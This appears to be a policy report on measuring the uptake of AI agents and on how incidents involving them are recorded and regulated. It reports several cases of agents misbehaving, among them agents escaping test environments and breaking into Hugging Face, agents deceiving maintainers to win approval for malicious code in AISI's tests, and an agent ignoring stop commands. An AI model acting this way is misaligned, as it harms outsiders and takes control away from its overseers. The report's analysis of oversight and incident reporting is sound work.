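Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks part of a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% did so from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The share reached 22% in July.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) does not separate agents from other AI. Its examples of AI are machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. "Virtual agent" is a common name for software that answers customers' questions, which may be an ordinary chatbot. A firm whose agent pays invoices and a firm whose telephone line recognises speech would both report using AI.

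The wording of the Census Bureau's question also changed recently. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI by that definition in mid-2025, compared with about 18% by the new one that winter. Use was growing, but some of the increase must come from the new question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms with AI now use it most often for sales and marketing (52%) and for strategy and business development (45%). Many of these firms might have answered no to the old question.

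Even the same firms give different answers to similar questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in a longer set of questions that winter, 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 23% said their workers used it for work tasks. Some workers evidently use AI at firms that haven't adopted it.

Survey results also depend on whether they count firms or workers. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that US firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. It suggests that this helps reconcile the Census Bureau's 18% with another estimate of 78%, which weights firms by number of employees. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results by employment, they got only 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two figures. The rest must come from different questions, samples or methods. Asking workers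 directly also gives higher figures. In finance, 63% of workers reported using AI for work, compared with 30% of firms.

In the EU, 20% of firms with at least 10 workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Business Forum's *Romanian companies fall behind on AI usage, says Eurostat* (2025). National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU average looks similar to the US figure, but the US survey also includes firms with fewer than 10 workers and counts only AI use in the last two weeks.

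Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gets its data from national surveys with harmonised questions. The Irish version, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), lists eight AI technologies, none of which is an agent. The closest is AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. A firm with an agent that processes invoices could tick that box and the boxes for analysing and generating language. It could also report using AI in accounting, where invoice processing is one of the examples. A firm whose software only reads invoices and suggests what to pay could give the same answers.

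The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1566* (2026) keeps the same eight technologies for 2027. An EU-wide official figure for agents is therefore unlikely before the 2028 survey, although a member state could add its own question sooner. The survey also leaves out banks, insurers and public administration. For households, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026) requires a question on whether people used generative AI tools privately, at work or in formal education, which would not distinguish using a chatbot from using an agent.

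The OECD's first employer and worker surveys, in early 2022, covered 2,053 firms and 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. They predate ChatGPT's release, so they can't serve as a baseline for today's agents. The OECD repeated both surveys in 2026 with revised questionnaires and more countries and sectors, so differences between the rounds may reflect new questions or respondents as well as wider use.

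### Surveys that ask about agents

In May and June, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries and asked directly about agents. The report on the survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Respondents said whether their organisation was experimenting with agents, piloting them or "scaling" them in at least one business function.

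| Stage of agent use | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Same group, 2026 | Revenue under $1 billion, 2025 | Same group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| No use | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large organisations, the share using agents rose only from 70% to 73%, while the share scaling them rose by 13 points. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from organisations that already had agents and began to use them more widely. An organisation can count as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department. In any single business function, no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

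These figures describe the respondents, who are not typical of firms in general. More than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, about four times the Census Bureau's figure for US firms. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for different response rates between countries but not for any tendency for people interested in AI to be more likely to respond. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI.

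Combining the two surveys gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. About a quarter of McKinsey's smaller organisations that use AI are scaling agents. If that were also true of the 22% of US firms that use AI, only about 5% of US firms would be scaling agents. This is a guess, since McKinsey's "smaller" organisations can have revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars, but it suggests that the share across the whole economy could be well below the 22% and 40% figures.

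Developers' use is higher still. Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey found that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily. This can't be compared with a share of firms, because it is a share of people who answered a programming site's survey, in an occupation that adopted agents early.

| Survey | Who is in it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, July 2026 | US employers of all sizes, except farms | AI in any business function | 22% of firms |
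| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 workers | AI technologies | 20% of firms |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | People who responded to its developer survey | Daily use of agents at work | 37% of respondents |

### Use by governments

The first two surveys in the table do not cover public administration. The US government asks federal agencies to list their uses of AI in a public inventory, which grew from about 700 entries in 2023 to over 3,600 in 2025.

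An inventory avoids some problems of a survey because it names actual systems, and outsiders can ask an agency about an entry. But the totals cover all kinds of AI, including systems that only classify images or predict demand. A tool may count as one entry whether five people or a whole department use it. Some of the fivefold increase may come from agencies keeping better lists. The totals are good evidence that agencies report many more uses of AI, but they don't show how many agencies use agents or how much work those agencies give them.

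A survey by the market research company IDC found a much higher rate, with 82% of 118 public-sector respondents reporting that they used agents. Salesforce, which publicised the survey, sells agents, including to governments.

If the respondents were a random sample, the standard error would be:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 118) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the true share of public bodies that use agents would probably lie between 75% and 89%.

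This margin allows only for chance, and the other errors could be much larger. Suppose that 60% of public bodies used agents, and that users were three times as likely as non-users to answer a survey about agents. The survey would get 180 replies from users for every 40 from non-users, so it would put the share using agents at 82%. That is 22 points too high, about three times the margin of error.

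Misunderstanding the question could add just as much error. About 97 of the 118 respondents said yes. If a quarter of those 97 were thinking of a chatbot, only 62% of the respondents used agents. With both problems, the true share among public bodies could be as low as 35%. These rates of bias are invented, and the real ones could be smaller. But a survey of 11,800 respondents with the same biases would be just as wrong, even though its margin of error would be only 0.7 points.

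The Census Bureau's survey has a milder version of the problem. About 117,000 businesses answered its longer set of questions, so the sampling error is tiny, but the response rate was around 10%. The survey is voluntary, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. If 18% of the firms that answered used AI but 12% of the others did, the true share would be under 13%. Weighting can correct for known differences between firms, such as size, but not for differences in their interest in AI.

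### Why more use may not mean more output

Even an accurate count of users would not show what they gain from agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release.

Some of the extra code may have gone into larger or better releases. But someone still has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade customers to install the software. At Anthropic, review became the constraint once agents wrote most of the code. Similarly, the invoice agent could prepare a week's payments in minutes, but if the finance director still approves them every Friday, suppliers won't get their money any sooner.

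McKinsey's results show a similar gap between people and firms. Eighty percent of its respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The earnings figure had hardly changed in a year, although the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%. The productivity and earnings figures are both self-reported, and even a real saving of an hour a day raises earnings only if the worker uses the time profitably or the firm pays for fewer hours. AI also costs money to run, and about 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it.

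The flat 37% is weaker evidence against agents than it appears. It covers all AI, and it counts how many respondents report any effect on earnings, so it would stay the same even if every firm that benefited doubled its gains. Samples of this size could also miss a true change of about 3 points.

Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build its own with coding agents. The benefits of such software may not show up in public releases, and the would-be supplier loses a sale. To find out whether agents raise productivity, a government would need to count the firms using them and also measure finished work, its quality and its full cost, preferably in firms that adopted agents at different times.

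### How an official survey could ask about agents

EIG (2026), a US policy research group, identifies several ways in which survey questions mismeasure AI use. Respondents may not understand a technical definition, some people don't know that their software contains AI, and use can range from an occasional experiment to a large share of the work. McKinsey's definition has the first problem, since the head of a small building firm may not know whether a product is based on a foundation model. The second is getting worse. As the ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025) points out, many products now include AI or claim to. (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

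Describing what the software does would probably work better than using the word "agent". A statistical office could ask:

> In the last month, did this organisation use AI software that carried out several steps of a task by itself and took actions, such as sending messages, changing records or code, placing orders or making payments? Include AI features in software you already had. Do not include software that only answers questions, drafts text for a person to use, or follows fixed rules.

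The respondent could answer yes, no or don't know. A month is long enough to include jobs such as payroll, which the Census Bureau's two-week period could miss. Firms that answered yes would then say which kinds of action the software took, how often they used it, and whether a person approved all, some or none of its actions. These answers would distinguish a firm that tried an agent once from one that lets an agent pay suppliers every day.

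Before launching the survey, the statistical office should check that firms understand the question by asking a few dozen of them to explain their answers. It should then keep the wording fixed. If it later has to change the question, it could give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. The difference between the halves would show how much of any change in the results came from the new wording. This is hard to tell from the published US figures for 2025.

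The statistics office should draw a random sample from an official business register and include firms of every size. If about 10% of firms use agents, roughly 3,500 responses from a simple random sample would give a margin of error of one percentage point. The office would need more responses to compare sectors, and it should sample large firms at a higher rate because they are few but employ many people. After weighting the results to correct for this, it should publish both the share of firms that use agents and the share of employees who work for those firms. A separate survey of workers could find uses of agents that managers don't know about.

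A high response rate matters more than a very large sample. Ireland requires firms by law to answer its survey, and other countries could do the same. Where a survey has to be voluntary, the statistics office could pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and telephone them until most had answered. If these firms used agents less than the firms that replied at once, the office could lower its estimate.

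Business surveys often leave out public bodies, so these need their own survey list. A survey could ask every national agency, since there are few of them, while a random sample would be enough for local authorities and schools. Each agency could also record in its AI inventory what actions a system may take, who approves those actions and how many people use the system.

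## How are incidents involving agents recorded and counted?

Governments mostly rely on two public collections of incidents to track how often agents do harm, because surveys and company records only show how much people use agents. The OECD runs one collection, using software to compile it from the news. Human editors maintain the other, the AI Incident Database (AIID). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The AIID has one record of the attack, and the OECD's collection has at least eleven.

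### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) starts with a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps. A small language model discards unrelated events, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

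The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards together. Eight of the 16 records at the top of the list were hazards, and four of those reported only warnings or debate, such as a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often AI has done harm.

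AIM's records of the Hugging Face attack show how duplicates arise. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that AIM is likely to file later coverage as a separate event. News of the attack continued for months. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, and new records followed as OpenAI admitted responsibility and more victims came to light. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives the wrong date for the attack, 22 July. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) merges it with unrelated cases at Meta and Anthropic, and a record from 4 September merges it with a copyright lawsuit. AIM therefore counted one attack many times. An incident in the news for only a day is unlikely to be duplicated, so the errors mostly inflate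 the counts of the most famous cases.

### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide what to do with it under the rules in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the event it describes. Editors add later articles, lawsuits and official inquiries to the incident's existing record. *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face attack, has 12 reports.

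To be recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a report must describe a specific event with harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, the AIID can record a case in which a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but it usually doesn't record cases in which a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

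The AIID's editors file a weakness that nobody has exploited as an "issue". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions testers who got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The editors would normally file this as an issue because it was a demonstration. If an attacker exploited the same weakness and someone noticed, they would file it as an incident.

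Human editors produce cleaner records than AIM but far fewer of them, and the number depends on where the editors look. The table shows new incidents per quarter, from Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, and his roundups for August to October, November to January and February to April.

| Quarter | Incidents added to the AIID |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
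| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The latest figure is 36% higher than the one before. However, Atherton had searched for older reports from Kosovo, and judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents are from there. He had also searched Balkan news sources in the previous quarter, so it's hard to say how much of the rise the Kosovo search explains. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. One record added that quarter is dated 2020, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

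Other trackers that show the same trend as the AIID may not be independent evidence for it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for example, uses language models to classify incidents the AIID has already collected.

### Can either collection isolate agents?

AIM labels many records by level of autonomy, but the label is a poor filter for agents. Five of the 16 records at the top of the September list had the highest autonomy level, and only two of those concerned AI agents. The other three covered planned combat drones, humanoid military robots and a central banker's warning about automated decisions in finance.

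The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a tag for "AI agent systems". Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use it only where there is evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools isn't enough, and neither is being marketed as an agent. Readers can use the tag to find cases, but editors have not systematically added it to older records, so a chart of tagged incidents would rise partly because the tag is new.

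Atherton's own grouping is looser. He put 11 of the 148 new incidents under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". They include an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, and a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after a stranger's prompt. The group also includes Google's allegation that scammers used its Gemini model to make fraudulent websites, which is misuse by people, and it omits several agent cases from late July that missed the cutoff. Neither collection offers a reliable count of agent incidents.

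Even with a perfect filter, the number of incidents would be a poor measure of harm, because one record can cover many instances or agents. The AIID has one record for 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites, and one for the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents.

### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends on at least four things:

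recorded incidents = jobs × share that cause harm × share of those that come to light × share of those that get recorded

Suppose that agents do three times as many jobs as the year before, the share of jobs that cause harm falls by a third, and the share of harmful jobs that journalists uncover rises by half. The number of recorded incidents would triple (3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 3), even though each job had become safer. Actual harm would double, because the growth in jobs outweighs the drop in risk per job. A headline that recorded incidents had tripled would be accurate but would mislead readers about both risk and harm.

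A government needs a denominator to turn a count of incidents into a rate. For the invoice agent, this would probably be the number of payments. Databases built from public reports don't contain such figures, and developers and the firms that use agents have most of them.

The OECD does use one denominator, the number of news stories. Its monitor shows that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. These figures are useful for studying media attention. But if AI news overall grows faster than news of incidents, the incident share falls even if harm is increasing.

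### How long discovery took in 2026

Four cases from 2026 show how late an incident can come to light. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) give the dates for AISI.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
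|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Agents act against outsiders during AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | AISI, 4 August |
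| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, when the government was told |

Hugging Face found the intruder but didn't know whose it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended. Following an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

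Counting from 11 July understates the delay. CyberScoop reports, citing OpenAI, that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than some of its own.

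Anthropic's earliest breach happened at least three months before the company disclosed it. In the Medicare case, the Australian government was told 84 days after the event, at least ten of them after the discovery. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, while a reporting deadline would shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

AISI was much quicker. Within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and general security monitoring caught it because AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI has since begun auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. The typical delay could be longer than in these four cases, since they include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

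### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's case also comes closest to a controlled measurement of how often agents overstep their limits. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, then searched every run for unsanctioned behaviour using automated scans and expert review. It found 19 actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

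Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, this is (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. The runs therefore provide weaker evidence than 122 independent trials would, and a correct interval would be wider.

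The 8.2% also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine are 21% of all 43 Mythos 5 runs, while the one is about 1% of the 79 runs with other models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 half as often, the overall rate would have been much lower with no change in any model's behavior.

Neither figure is a reliable guide to how an invoice agent would behave. AISI gave the agents open internet access and a hacking task, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. These models are not sold in this configuration, and AISI is still unsure whether the agents knew that the people they were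 targeting were real.

The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower than in AISI's test, but the number of jobs is far higher. As a made-up example, if agents did ten million jobs a day and one in a million led to an unsanctioned action against an outsider, there would be ten such actions a day. The test shows the behaviour is possible, but only records of real use could show how common it is.

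### What each kind of reporting catches

Organisations know most about their own incidents because they hold the logs. AISI published its account a week after discovery and included the number of runs, which no journalist could have obtained. But an organisation that discloses its own incident chooses what to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to study only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore leaves out most of the period in which OpenAI missed warning signs. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, notes suspicions that companies' admissions were a publicity stunt.

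Journalists can fill some of the gaps. Reuters quoted an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, who said that OpenAI's agent had also compromised one of Modal's customers. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees who warned about security months earlier. But the press covers what is new or dramatic, and a small firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier is unlikely to make the national news. Atherton's work on Kosovo shows that databases can miss even cases that local media have covered.

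Mandatory reporting can cover firms that would rather stay silent, and a regulator can ask every firm for the same facts, including the number of jobs. The next section covers which authorities can already demand this. However, firms can only report incidents they have noticed. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within three days of discovery would not have sped up disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI went public the day after it learned of its role. In the Medicare case, the same rule would have brought the report forward by at least a week.

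Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. The reports help find hazards before anyone is hurt, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is because they are voluntary.

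A similar system for agents would cover events that a built-in safeguard stopped, which the AIID usually leaves out. It could have included the escapes that came before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's internal warnings evidently didn't work. If its researchers had reported the escapes to a body outside their own management, someone might have asked in June why agents kept leaving their test environments, though this is speculation.

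### Objections to a wide duty to report

The most practical objection to mandatory reporting is the number of reports it could produce. In August 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked at least 21,000 actions by the company's own agents. If each one required a report, a regulator would receive nearly 700 a day from a single company, and a serious case could easily go unread. A rule could instead require an individual report only when an agent acts without authorisation on someone else's system, or when only an outsider's intervention prevents harm. Companies could report routine blocks as a monthly total, together with the number of actions checked. Atherton and McGregor similarly tell editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm.

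Companies also worry that a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit or an official inquiry. According to the OECD's records, the Hugging Face attack led to investigations by Alabama and the EU. A company that expects lawsuits or investigations has reason to define "incident" narrowly, or to avoid looking hard for incidents. Aviation reporting systems protect people who report honest mistakes. Such protection would suit an engineer who reports a near miss, but it is harder to justify for a company whose agents have damaged someone else's business, because the victim would bear the loss. A compromise would protect near-miss reports from penalties but still allow claims for actual damage.

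Finally, a detailed report could help attackers by exposing an unrepaired weakness. This is a good reason to delay publication, but a weak one for not telling the authorities or the victims. Before publishing anything, AISI notified GitHub, the platform its agents had used, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. A regulator could receive the full account in confidence and publish only the dates, the outcome and the number of people affected. Outsiders could not then check the explanation, as happened when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, so the regulator would need staff able to check it.

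## What information about agents can governments obtain?

A government can collect public data on agents, ask companies for access, require reports by law, or use the technical records that agents and their hosts produce.

| Route | What a government can learn | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Which tools and products exist, what surveys find, which incidents reach the news | Shows little of what happens inside firms |
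| Voluntary access | What a model can do before release, and sometimes how its safeguards work | The company can refuse or set conditions |
| Legal duties | Serious incidents, risk assessments, answers to formal questions | Cover only certain companies and events, and the companies write the reports |
| Technical records | What a particular agent did, step by step | Companies hold most of the records, and some agents leave none |

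Governments can obtain public data without anyone's co-operation, and some laws are making more of it available. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each new model. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems, but the public will not see entries in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

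### Access by agreement

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with the developers. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and give it access to major new models before and after release.

Government testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI can get much more information about a model than a customer can. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models with their hacking safeguards switched off. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had fixed them within one business day. Such tests reveal a lot about a model's abilities and weaknesses, but very little about who uses it or for what.

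A body that depends on agreements cannot compel a company to cooperate. The European Commission was in this position in May 2026, before its legal powers began. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, but they had not yet discussed access. AISI was then the only public body to have tested Mythos directly, so the EU knew less than the UK about a model that could attack networks in both.

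In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company instead of receiving a finished model to test. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that such evaluators could learn a lot but might be free to publish little of it. A government would benefit only if the evaluators could pass on their findings, and because the pledges are voluntary, the companies could presumably withdraw them.

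### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

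A signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, information in three stages:

- During training, it notifies the office when it expects a model to cross the threshold for systemic risk.
- It submits its framework for assessing and reducing risks within five business days of confirming it.
- By the time the model goes on the market, it submits a report on that model's test results and safeguards. It can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith.

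After that, the developer has to report serious incidents. The table compares the EU's deadlines with those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | What must be reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
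| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

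California's definition of an incident may matter more than its 15-day reporting deadline. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require a report. The attack fits much better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks.

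SB 53 provides more information about what happens inside companies. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An agent used only by a developer's own staff has no customers to complain about it, so without these summaries a regulator might not hear about it until it attacked someone.

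Gardhouse and colleagues point out that under the two American laws, who must report depends mainly on the developer's size. This avoids the difficult job of classifying each agent by risk, but a dangerous agent from a small company could go unreported. The EU does classify systems by risk, and providers of high-risk ones must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. It has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Even then, the invoice agent would probably not be covered, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

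### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models once they are on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

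The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. All the leading companies that Virkkunen's office had questioned about safety had replied by early November.

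The replies were evidently incomplete, since on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

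ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the European Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

If the answers are still inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so EU fines are a far more serious threat to a large company, if the Commission is willing to impose them.

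Whether the Act applies to these incidents at all is also disputed. Both companies' agents attacked outsiders during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. However, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working company is in practice operating in those conditions, even if nobody planned it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have the least authority over testing, the stage at which the summer's worst known incidents happened.

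### Does the EU rely too much on reports made before release?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement". An agent's tools and permissions can change after release, so a developer's report may be accurate when filed but omit the risks that matter a year later. The Act requires developers to update their risk assessments, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that periodic reports can satisfy this requirement without showing how agents currently behave.

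For developers of the most capable models, this criticism understates what the Act provides for on paper after a model is released. Signatories of the Code must monitor their models on the market, collect user feedback and report serious incidents. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, whistleblowers have legal protection, and a panel of scientists can issue formal alerts. The AI Office can also demand information at any time, and it did so within a month of gaining the power.

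It is much more convincing for ordinary agents. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster because a third-party tool misread an account number, the model's developer may never hear of it. Under the Act, the firm has no duty to report the loss, and the tool's maker is probably neither a model provider nor a system provider. Even if the case were serious enough to report, someone would have to establish that the model caused the loss, which is difficult when the model, the tool and the firm's settings all played a part. Similar losses at many other firms could go unreported for the same reasons.

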